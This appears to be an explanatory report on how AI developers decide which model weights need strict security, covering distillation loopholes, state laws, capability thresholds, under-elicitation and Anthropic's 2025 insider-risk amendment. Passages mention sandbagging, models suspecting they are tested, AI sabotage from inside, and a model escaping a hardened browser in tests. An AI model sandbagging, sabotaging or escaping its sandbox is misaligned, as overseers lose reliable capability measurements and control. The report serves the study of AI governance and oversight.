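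| Distilled student, 40 GB | Covered | Missed | Missed unless the teacher counts | Depends on the result |
| One piece of 400, 5 GB | Covered | Missed | Unclear | Missed, as it can't run alone |
| Spelling checker, 0.2 GB | Covered needlessly | Exempt | Exempt unless the teacher counts | Exempt |

A rule based on lineage covers every file that matters, but it also covers files that don't, such as the spelling checker. If staff use Heron to write or clean training data, every later model trained on that data counts as a descendant. Before long the protected class contains nearly everything the company makes, and researchers have a good argument for weakening the rules on all of it.

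A lineage rule also doesn't cover a model that the developer trains from scratch, even one more dangerous than Heron, because it has no protected parent. Someone has to put such a model in the protected class for another reason.

Size is the easiest property to check, since a script can read it from the storage system, but it is also the easiest to change. A researcher who compresses Heron to 4 bits removes it from the protected class, probably unintentionally, and anyone who wants to remove it can split the file. Training compute is harder to manipulate because it is a fact about how the model was made. But nobody can read it from the file, so a rule based on compute depends on training records. It also depends on what the developer counts as part of a training run, as heron-31 shows.

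A definition based on capability is closest to the reason for protecting weights, and it's the only one of these definitions that can distinguish a dangerous student model from a harmless one. But it protects a file only after somebody has tested it, and a developer with forty checkpoints and a few hundred fine-tunes won't test them all. A low score may also be misleading. The complaint sorter would score badly on a test of biological knowledge if it has learned to reply only with the name of a department, but a little more fine-tuning might bring the knowledge back, so testers would have to try that before they believed the score.

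Combining these rules works better than using any one alone. Capability or compute can determine which parent models are protected, and lineage can extend the label to everything made from their weights. A student model or small tool can then lose the label if a test shows it is harmless, but untested files stay protected.

### The distillation loophole

Rules based on training compute work particularly poorly for distilled models. Training the student may take little compute because the compute-intensive work went into training the teacher, so whether the student is protected depends heavily on whether the rule counts the teacher's compute.

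As a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. In Heron's case, a student with 20 billion parameters that trains on 2 trillion tokens would use about 2.4 × 10²³ operations, or 0.24% of a 10²⁶ threshold. Adding Heron's own training brings the total to just over 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue for the larger number in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. They want a count to include everything a developer spends on developing a model, such as training a teacher, preparing datasets and trying out versions that are later abandoned. They argue that a narrow count gives developers a reason to move work into whatever category is exempt. They criticise earlier Frontier Model Forum guidelines, which recommended leaving out abandoned branches and counting only end-to-end training.

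Casper and colleagues' main case is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024 that DeepSeek reported had direct development costs of under $6 million. They say V3's development relied heavily on distillation from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and that the reported figure left out the cost of training R1. They conclude that the true cost was much greater. The case shows that a low reported cost can be misleading, but the size of the omission is uncertain because DeepSeek hadn't reported what R1 cost to develop either.

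Under the proposal, a developer wouldn't have to count the compute behind a model it downloaded for free, partly because the figures are often impossible to find and partly because everyone else can download the same model. A developer could exploit this exemption by publishing a half-finished model and then building on it without counting the earlier compute. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators may want to keep counting anything the same developer released recently, for instance within the six months before the new project began. Developers could also leave out work that only reduces risks to society, if they can justify this in an auditable, itemised report.

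This approach was meant to help regulators decide which models to oversee, and it is less useful for deciding who may open a file. If a developer counts all of the teacher's compute, the spelling checker is also assigned 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and the compute rule covers too much in the same way as the lineage rule. Casper and colleagues recognise a related difficulty, that models differing only by a small amount of fine-tuning will often, but not always, behave alike. They suggest that policymakers may want to regulate developers or whole model families instead of single models, and leave the practical details to others.

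### Testing whether one model came from another

A lineage rule needs a way to establish lineage when job records are missing or disputed. Hashes identify only exact copies, so a tester has to compare the models' parameters.

One simple measure is cosine similarity. The tester multiplies each parameter in one matrix by the parameter in the same position in the other, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the two matrices' lengths. A matrix's length is the square root of the sum of its squared parameters. Identical matrices score 1. Two unrelated matrices with n parameters each, scattered independently around zero, typically score within about 1/√n of zero, which is roughly 0.0001 for 67.1 million parameters.

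Related matrices score far higher. If fine-tuning shifts a matrix by 1% of its length in an unrelated direction, the similarity is 1/√(1 + 0.01²), or about 0.99995. If compression adds rounding errors equal to 10% of its length, the similarity is about 0.995. An equal average of Heron and an unrelated model of the same scale scores about 0.71 against Heron. Real matrices aren't perfectly random, so a careful tester would also score some pairs of models known to be unrelated, for comparison. But the gap is large enough that an ordinary fine-tune or compressed copy should be easy to recognise.

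A high score doesn't show which model came first. If two teams separately fine-tune the same published model, their results will closely resemble each other even though neither team used the other's work. Someone can also hide a copy by rearranging it. In a typical layer, the order of the internal units doesn't affect the output, so a person can shuffle the rows of one matrix and the columns of the next to match. The model works exactly as before, but a position-by-position comparison gives a score near zero. The tester would first have to work out the shuffle, for example by looking for matching rows.

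Comparing parameters won't work for a distilled student, whose matrices may not even have the same shape as Heron's. The tester has to compare behaviour instead, looking for phrases or mistakes that the student shares with Heron but with few other models. This is weaker evidence, because if people have posted Heron's answers online, an unrelated model may have learned the same habits from them.

False alarms also matter more when derivatives are rare. A behavioural test might correctly flag 95% of students and wrongly flag 2% of other models. If a developer ran it on 10,000 models, of which 20 were students of Heron, it would flag 19 of the students and about 200 other models, so fewer than one flagged model in ten would be a student. That's accurate enough to decide which owners to question, but not to decide a model's label. A record from the job that trained the student would settle the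 question with much less work, which is a reason to make such records automatic and hard to edit.

### What the law covers

Governments have faced the same problem of definition, and their answers differ mainly in how they treat derivatives. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department created an export class for model weights. Its rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models to anyone in any country. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the class covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A closed-weight model is one whose developer hasn't published the weights, so publishing them would have taken a model out of the class. The government has since rescinded the rule.

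The European Commission's guidelines on the EU's AI Act come closest to a lineage definition. Under the Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" once its training passes 10²⁵ operations, and its developer then has extra duties, including adequate cybersecurity. The Commission acknowledges that distillation, quantisation and merging make it hard to say where one model ends, so it treats a model's life as beginning with the large pre-training run that builds its general abilities. Any later development by the same company, or on its behalf, "forms part of the same model's lifecycle rather than giving rise to new models".

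On that reading, heron-31, the compressed copy and the version without refusals all count as the same model, Heron. The status of a distilled student is less certain. The Commission mentions distillation as one way of developing a model, but a student with a large pre-training run of its own might count as a new model. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

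A different test applies when another company modifies the model. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, that company becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and its duties are then limited to the modification. The original developer can't use this test to have its own fine-tune treated as a separate model. If the company modifying the model doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others, according to Freshfields, another law firm.

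For Heron, a third is 4 × 10²⁵ operations. By the same rule of thumb, fine-tuning it on a million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁸, less than a millionth of that, so a company could remove Heron's refusals without coming near the threshold. The threshold may be reasonable for deciding who has to write the documentation, but it would be a bad way to decide which files need protection.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations (archived in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). A foundation model must be trained on a broad dataset, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The operation count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies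 to a preceding foundation model.

The last part prevents a developer from stopping just below the threshold, calling the model finished and doing the rest as fine-tuning. But the definition doesn't mention distillation or checkpoints. A student model with its own parameters is arguably not a modification of Heron, in which case Heron's compute doesn't count towards the student's total. Read literally, the definition also puts heron-31 below the threshold, at 9.3 × 10²⁵ operations, although a court might well treat it as part of Heron.

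New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally had a distillation clause. The earlier text from the New York State Senate covers any frontier model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covers any model made by applying "knowledge distillation" to one of those, if the distilled model's compute cost exceeds $5 million.

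That clause left out some distilled models. If Heron's compute cost $150 million and the student's cost the same per operation, the student's compute cost $300,000 in total, and the student wasn't covered. A student of a student wasn't covered either, because the teacher had to belong to the first kind. The New York State Senate's bill text also defined knowledge distillation as a supervised technique that trains a smaller model "with similar or equivalent capabilities". A developer could have argued that its student fell outside this definition because it was as large as the teacher or much less capable.

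In March 2026 Hochul signed amendments that removed the clause. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Cooley, describes the new definition as almost a copy of California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same 10²⁶ threshold and the same wording on later fine-tuning. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Removing the clause narrowed the class, but the amendments also widened it by dropping a cost condition. The old first category required both high compute and high cost, so it excluded models that were cheap to train.

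Both states also require large frontier developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million, to publish and follow a framework that describes how they secure "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Both define a model weight as a numerical parameter in a frontier model that is adjusted through training and helps determine how inputs become outputs. Because this definition applies to individual parameters, it covers the weights in each of Heron's 400 pieces. It is less clear whether it covers an adapter, because an adapter's parameters are arguably not "in" Heron until somebody combines the two.

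Neither act defines "unreleased". If it means that customers can't yet use the model, Heron's final weights lose this protection on launch day, although they are just as worth stealing as the day before. It makes more sense to read "unreleased" as "the developer hasn't published the weights", in which case the finished model would stay protected along with its checkpoints.

The word "unauthorized" matters more for reclassification. Once heron-31 is labelled a "research file", the developer's own rules authorize Dana to open it. Running it on the company's machines also doesn't modify or transfer any weights. The developer could still have broken its framework if the framework promised two-party control for every checkpoint. If it promised that control only for "restricted weights", the promise would also have stopped covering heron-31 after the relabelling.

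## How capability findings move a model between security tiers

If a developer chooses which parent models to protect based on their capabilities, and everything made from a parent inherits its label, a single finding about Heron determines the rules for its forty checkpoints, its compressed copies and its fine-tunes, without anyone editing their labels individually. A committee that decides in March that Heron is less dangerous than it looked in January therefore downgrades all of them, and it may be right to do so.

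### From a test score to a set of safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches Critical when it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

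In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if it can, for example, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems and write working exploits for them, all without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal.

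OpenAI's procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Staff run automated tests. Each has a score, fixed in advance, which indicates that the model may have reached a threshold.
2. They put the results into a report, with anything that affects how far to trust the scores.
3. An internal committee decides that the model has crossed the threshold, that it hasn't, or that it needs deeper study, such as testing by outside experts.
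4. The finding determines the safeguards. High requires strong security controls during development, and usually protections against misuse before release. Critical requires safeguards during development even if OpenAI never plans to release the model, and a halt to further development until the company has specified what a Critical standard of protection is.

In the third step, the committee weighs all the evidence, including the quality of the tests, so the scores alone don't decide the outcome. Its decision also applies to models it never reviewed. If OpenAI has found a model below High, versions that it distils, fine-tunes or quantises from that model ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to think their abilities have risen significantly. Derived models therefore inherit low findings, including mistaken ones, just as they inherit high findings under the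 lineage rule.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) ties fewer fixed requirements to each threshold. Since a rewrite in February, the policy has called for a strong argument that risk is low instead of a fixed list of controls, and it has separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The two differ widely on security for weights. Once a model can replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers have security at roughly the fourth of five levels on a scale devised by RAND. Anthropic itself plans to cover a wider set of uses at that point, with protections at least as strong as those it gave Claude Opus 4. An Anthropic model can therefore cross a threshold without its weights getting better protection.

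Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers all of Anthropic's public models, plus any internal model that the company has determined could pose significantly greater risks than the models in an earlier report. For internal models, only the risks from sabotage by the AI itself and from automated research count. A model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research is always in scope, but a helpful-only variant wouldn't be in scope for alarming laboratory skills alone. Leaving a model out of the report doesn't loosen access to its weights, but it gives outsiders less information to compare with the model's security tier.

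The policy lets Anthropic analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a single section on misalignment in models other than Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. Grouping makes sense in principle because forty separate analyses of Heron's checkpoints would mostly repeat each other. But the result depends on which model represents the group, so testers should examine the most capable and least restricted member. If they test the finished Heron and it refuses a third of their questions, they learn little about heron-31, which has no safety training.

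The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework follows a similar pattern. The company calls its thresholds critical capability levels, runs early-warning tests meant to identify a model before it reaches one, and recommends security levels based on RAND's scale.

### Astra's move to Critical

OpenAI's Astra is an example of a model moving to a stricter security tier. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after a few days of internal tests, the company could not rule out that the upcoming model was Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI introduced stricter controls, including isolated test environments and stronger protection and encryption of model weights, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* described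 this as possibly the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, describes some of the delays and extra computing that came with the higher tier. A significant number of Astra workloads had yet to move to more secure systems, and the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) was on hold. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

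On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as Critical, the first OpenAI model at that level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. It may have seen the answers in training, which would have inflated the score, so OpenAI built a new set of 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on them than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

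Most of the protection took effect while the model's capabilities were still in doubt, and the formal designation came 25 days after the first announcement. This order is right because waiting for certainty would have left the weights under weaker rules for those 25 days.

OpenAI described many of Astra's safeguards and judged them sufficient for release, but outsiders can't check them against a Critical standard that the company published beforehand. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model became Critical. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still cited the April 2025 version in late October 2026. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that version, had objected that the company hadn't worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

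By then the top tier, Critical, also included GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheap model that OpenAI suggests for jobs such as copying invoices into accounting software. Terra has the protections built for Astra. As a tier gains everyday products, more staff have innocent reasons to want one moved out of it.

### How a model comes down

Further testing is the simplest way to move a model to a lower tier. When Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in the higher tier as a precaution, it reserved the right to move the model back down. Anthropic explained that the model had clearly outperformed Claude Sonnet 3.7 on its key tests, and that determining a model's status takes longer as the model nears a threshold. The higher tier included the two-party rule for weights, so a finding about biological weapons could have removed the need for a second approver.

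Lowering a model's security tier should require stronger evidence than raising it. Anthropic could raise Opus 4's tier while still unsure whether the model had crossed the capability threshold. To lower the tier, the company would have had to determine that the model had not crossed it, and another month without alarming results wouldn't have shown that.

A developer can also revise the threshold rather than the finding. Anthropic did this three times between April and July 2026. Version 3.1, in April, changed the policy's definition of the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic called the version's changes mostly clarifications but acknowledged that some changes to this threshold were substantive. Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", with no further explanation in the changelog. Version 3.4,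 in July, changed the research threshold again, and Anthropic explained that change at more length.

The research threshold depends partly on whether AI has doubled the speed of AI progress. Anthropic defines a doubling as two years' progress in one year. If models normally improve ninefold a year by its measure of scale and efficiency, they would have to improve 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. The new pace must be double both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without that help.

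Version 3.4 dealt with a case in which AI speeds up research while something else slows it down. If the normal pace is 1, a chip shortage would have cut it to 0.5, and AI tools bring it back to 1, then AI has doubled the pace from what it would have been. Anthropic decided that this doesn't count. The pace would have to reach 2, so AI would have to quadruple it. Anthropic reasoned that if the slowdown keeps cancelling the speed-up, progress may continue as before, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. This reasoning is coherent, but it makes the threshold harder to reach than if the doubling counted.

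Competitors can also affect the safeguards. OpenAI may lower its requirements if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's policy has a related condition. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a model that crosses the research threshold, it will delay development as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. A rival's progress could therefore end the delay with no new finding about Anthropic's own model. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the policy's greater transparency but raises the concern that other companies will use the policy as an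 excuse to weaken their commitments.

Whether Heron's weights still need strict protection depends largely on how the competitor released its model. If the competitor published the weights of an equally dangerous model, stealing Heron would add little to what criminals already have. If it only sold access with poor filters, it can still close accounts, whereas nobody could shut off a stolen copy of Heron.

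The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI exempts a model from its security commitment if the model's capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. The principle is sound, but "inferior" is ambiguous when models are good at different things. Suppose a published model beats Heron at mathematics, coding and translation, while Heron is better at planning experiments with viruses. An average score would rank Heron as inferior and exempt it. The comparison should therefore cover each dangerous ability separately.

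It should also cover the whole family. Heron-31 may score below a published model because it's unfinished, but more training would turn it into Heron. The European Commission considers a model's later development part of the same model, which is a good reason not to exempt a checkpoint on its own.

### Weak tests

A model can end up in too low a tier without anyone moving it there. Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full ability in a test, and under-elicitation means that the testers drew out too little. Suppose Heron enters the restricted class if it can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks:

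| How the testers run it | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Public version, which refuses 60% of the tasks and solves half of the rest | 0.4 × 0.5 | 20% |
| Helpful-only version, one attempt per task | 0.5 | 50% |
| Helpful-only version, three attempts and a tool that shows whether each one worked | 1 − 0.5³ | 87.5% |

(The last row assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success. Some real tasks would defeat Heron every time, so the gain would be smaller.)

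An attacker with the weights would use something like the last arrangement. If the testers stop at either of the others, Heron stays out of the restricted class and all 300 researchers can open it. Comparing the labels with last month's won't reveal the mistake, because nobody has edited one. The inventory is also complete, and the hashes match. Somebody has to reread the test report and check how hard the testers tried.

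OpenAI aims to avoid this by testing models at their highest settings, with negligible refusals and the best available supporting software. Even so, it treats any single result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Better software can make the same weights more dangerous a year later, so a finding of low capability becomes less reliable with age.

A model might also perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's approach is to find a testing method that overcomes it, or else to assume a cautious upper limit on what the model could do. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its public counterpart, Fable 5.2, voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their real-world behaviour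 harder to predict, though it doesn't show that they held anything back.

A model's tier also depends on how its capability is measured. OpenAI has proposed that developers share capability limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A limit based on perplexity alone could therefore put a model that reasons well in too low a tier. OpenAI proposes combining perplexity with other tests, but outsiders can't verify the perplexity figures it has published.

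### Honest and convenient reassessments

Suppose Heron's developer retests the model and moves it down a tier just before a deadline the developer would have missed under the stricter rules. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the developer lowered the tier to meet the deadline, because people also tend to put off testing until a deadline is near.

The full record of test runs would be better evidence. Suppose a test has 20 tasks, 8 successes put a model in the higher tier, and the model has an even chance of succeeding at each task. It will score 7 or lower about 13% of the time. If a team runs the test three times and reports only the lowest score, the chance of reporting 7 or lower rises to about 35%. This can happen even if every run is conducted properly, so a reviewer has to know how many runs there were. The reviewer should also check that the retest gave the model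 at least as many attempts and tools as the original test.

It would also help if the developer wrote down in advance what result would change the tier. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel, and asks what higher score would have triggered its second biology threshold. Anthropic used to rely more on tests specified in advance, but it stopped requiring them in 2024, arguing that they can miss new risks or be too cautious. The objection is fair, but a developer can record what it expects and explain any later departure.

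*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts what happened after a change to Anthropic's research threshold took effect on July 8. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted version and calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

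Anthropic narrowed the threshold a week before it may have crossed it, which invites suspicion, but it published its reasoning and let METR see the figures. On November 10 it also announced in a share-offering document that it had met the revised threshold, which makes it unlikely that the revision was designed to avoid meeting it.

However, the announcement that Anthropic had met the threshold is hard to apply to any particular model, because the company hasn't named one that crosses it. Anthropic based the announcement on what it expects from future models, and a day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. thezvi disputes that judgement, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3. Under Anthropic's policy, a model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable",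 and certain duties, including some outside reviews, depend on that classification.

### Fable and Mythos

A model can have one security tier for its weights and several sets of rules for its users. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 1, 2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Only vetted people and organisations have direct access to Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

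Anthropic ran its catastrophic risk tests on Mythos. It judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon, but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Testing only Fable would have been under-elicitation, because Fable's filters would have hidden some of what the model can do.

Safeguards on the product can change a great deal without affecting the case for protecting the weights. Anthropic released version 5.2 in November, and Help Net Security reported that Fable blocked about 55% fewer requests than before in early testing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine to apply for Mythos. Approved organisations get access to a product that refuses fewer requests, but they don't get a copy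 of the weights.

The reverse mistake would be to conclude that Fable's weights need less protection because Fable is safe enough for the general public. Fable and Mythos run on the same weights, but a developer that labels files by product name could easily assign different tiers to the two products' copies. Matching the copies by hash or job record would prevent this.

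## Published cases in which developers narrowed what their rules covered

A developer can leave a model in its security tier and change which attackers that tier has to stop. Anthropic did this in May 2025, shortly before it first used the tier. It published both versions of the rule.

### The footnote of May 2025

Anthropic then sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was the default, and ASL-3 was for models that might, for example, significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each level had a deployment standard covering misuse by users and a security standard covering theft of the weights.

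The ASL-3 security standard listed the attackers it covered: hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. A footnote to "internal employees" set out the exceptions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on May 14, rewrote the footnote but did not change the list. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

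| | Before (version 2.1, March 31, 2025) | After (version 2.2, May 14, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Insider risk that Anthropic will mitigate | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
| Insiders out of scope | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| Who counts as sophisticated | No definition in the footnote | Anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or can request time-limited access |
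| Who counts as basic | No definition in the footnote | Anyone who has neither persistent nor time-limited access to those systems |

Anthropic's policy previously excepted only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and under a state's control, so it still covered an employee who stole weights for money, however skilled. The new footnote excepts insiders who meet either condition. It also classes insiders as basic or sophisticated by whether they can request access to the relevant systems, regardless of skill, so a researcher with that ability is excepted even if he has never hacked anything.

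Dana, who can request eight hours with heron-31, would also be a sophisticated insider. Two-party control is largely meant to stop people like her, and Anthropic applied it to Opus 4's weights even though its standard no longer required the company to stop such insiders. That is better than requiring protection and not providing it, but as far as these insiders are concerned, Anthropic could later relax the control and still meet the standard.

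The two definitions also overlap. Before Dana makes her request, she counts as basic because she has no access, and as sophisticated because she can ask for it. Anthropic presumably meant the second definition to take precedence, since otherwise people would move in and out of scope several times a week.

Defining the exception by access causes a worse problem when somebody reclassifies a file. Suppose 40 of Heron's 300 researchers can request access to systems that process restricted weights. The standard then covers theft by the other 260. If somebody relabels heron-31 as a research file, all 300 can open it at any time, so on a literal reading all 300 become sophisticated insiders and the standard covers none of them. The looser the access, the fewer insiders the developer has to protect against. (Anthropic also expected to minimise and monitor access to weights under the same standard,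 which would count against such a change.)

In the amendment, Anthropic narrowed the set of threats it had to protect against before it could say it met its own standard. The amendment didn't relabel anything or give anyone permission to open weights, and Opus 4's weights went into the stricter tier. If Heron's developer made the same change, Dana would still need a second approver afterward.

### Anthropic's reasons

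In the policy's changelog, Anthropic explained the change by saying that the models ASL-3 was meant for didn't warrant protection against either group of insiders. It gave a reason for each of two capability thresholds.

The weapons threshold concerned large numbers of people getting hold of an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets a model to ignore its safeguards, than through theft. It added that relatively few employees might be able to steal a model, so they didn't significantly affect the risk.

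That is a sensible point about likelihood, but one thief may be enough. If an employee stole the weights and published them, anyone could get an unguarded copy, and Anthropic couldn't patch it the way it could patch a jailbreak. The small number of employees able to do this is reassuring only if each of them is also unlikely to try.

The other threshold concerned a model that could do everything a junior researcher working remotely for Anthropic does. The company argued that the danger generally didn't depend on stolen weights, but came from AI systems that might sabotage its work from inside. This is a little odd, because the same policy required any model that crossed this threshold to meet the ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to prevent weight theft. If theft mattered enough to require that standard, Anthropic needed a better reason to leave out the employees best placed to commit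 it.

### Greenblatt's objections

The day after Opus 4 came out, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) criticised the change in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, writing that Anthropic had "quietly weakened" its security requirements about a week before announcing the protections. He credited the company for logging the change and publishing a marked-up comparison. In its public record of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) calls the amendment a "minor revision".

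He doubted that the change was minor, because Anthropic hadn't disclosed how many employees could get access or explained what "systems that process model weights" meant. He guessed that the phrase covered anyone who could work with weights other than through a tightly restricted interface, which might be a large share of the technical staff.

If so, the exception also affects protection against outsiders. Criminal hackers, whom the standard still covered, often break into a company by taking over an employee's account. Greenblatt doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected against them without being protected against the employees whose accounts they would use. This is probably his best point about the wording, and it doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

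He also pointed out that staff can judge their employer's security by asking how easily they could steal the weights. If the company doesn't aim to prevent theft by staff, finding that it would be easy no longer shows that anything is wrong, and they have less reason to complain.

Greenblatt had some sympathy for the changelog's argument about weapons, though he thought that people might steal a valuable model for other reasons and that it could then spread widely. He rejected its argument about automated research. He argued that a model just past the automated research threshold could speed up AI research considerably, so a less careful developer that stole it would gain a lot. He also argued that the standard had to be good enough for every model up to the next threshold, which he considered very high.

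Greenblatt's most serious concern was that Anthropic may have broken its policy before changing it. The policy required ASL-3 safeguards for a model as soon as Anthropic couldn't show that the model was safely below a threshold. If that happened with Opus 4 before May 14, Anthropic needed security that met the old footnote. Greenblatt suspected that its security met only the new footnote, because he saw little other reason for the change.

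He allowed for several other explanations:

- Anthropic may have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too costly to keep. It could, for example, have deleted every copy of the weights outside secure storage until the new version took effect.
- A late security check, which the policy didn't require, may have found a weakness, and Anthropic may have used temporary measures until it amended the footnote. Greenblatt thought it would be bad to depend on such a late check.
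- Anthropic may have made its decision about Opus 4's capabilities after May 14, leaving only eight days before release. He hoped this was wrong, and thought it would be especially bad if the company had delayed the tests until the requirement was lower.

The policy partly supports the first explanation, because it let the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network built for that purpose. Version 2.2 also described ASL-2 as appropriate for all of Anthropic's current models, but this is weak evidence because "current" may have meant the models already on sale.

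The timing is suspicious, but the published documents don't settle the question. Two dates would help a lot: when Anthropic decided it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, and when it last checked its security against the old footnote.

Anthropic had been more forthcoming about an earlier change. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished a round of capability tests three days after its three-month deadline, and in the same update it extended the deadline to six months. Loosening a rule just after missing it looks bad, but Anthropic disclosed the lapse and explained that the short interval led to rushed testing, so readers could judge the excuse. In May 2025, Anthropic gave reasons for the new rule but did not clearly state whether it had met the old one.

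Greenblatt wrote that a temporary period of weaker security for Opus 4 wasn't that big a deal, and that most other developers had worse policies. He was more worried about what the episode implied for a time when models are stronger and outsiders still have to take a company's word for its compliance.

### Whether cloud staff are insiders

Anthropic's weights also sit on machines that other companies own. Oliver Habryka, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (RSP is short for Responsible Scaling Policy), argued that this put the company in breach of version 2.2. His argument on the forum LessWrong went roughly as follows:

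1. The standard covers corporate espionage teams, and makes no exception for those at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
2. Customers can use Claude through all three companies' clouds in many regions, so its weights must be in many of their data centres.
3. If a senior executive at one of them approved it, an espionage team could get almost unlimited physical access to those machines.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights, since ordinary data centres lack most of the protections that Anthropic itself has recommended against physical attack.

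Habryka thought such a theft unlikely. He estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He complained that Anthropic had promised protection against a class of attackers without limiting the promise to those likely to try.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said instead that the May amendment had put this threat out of scope. He read "insider" to mean anyone with authorised access, whoever employs them, and thought this was close to the definition used by the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

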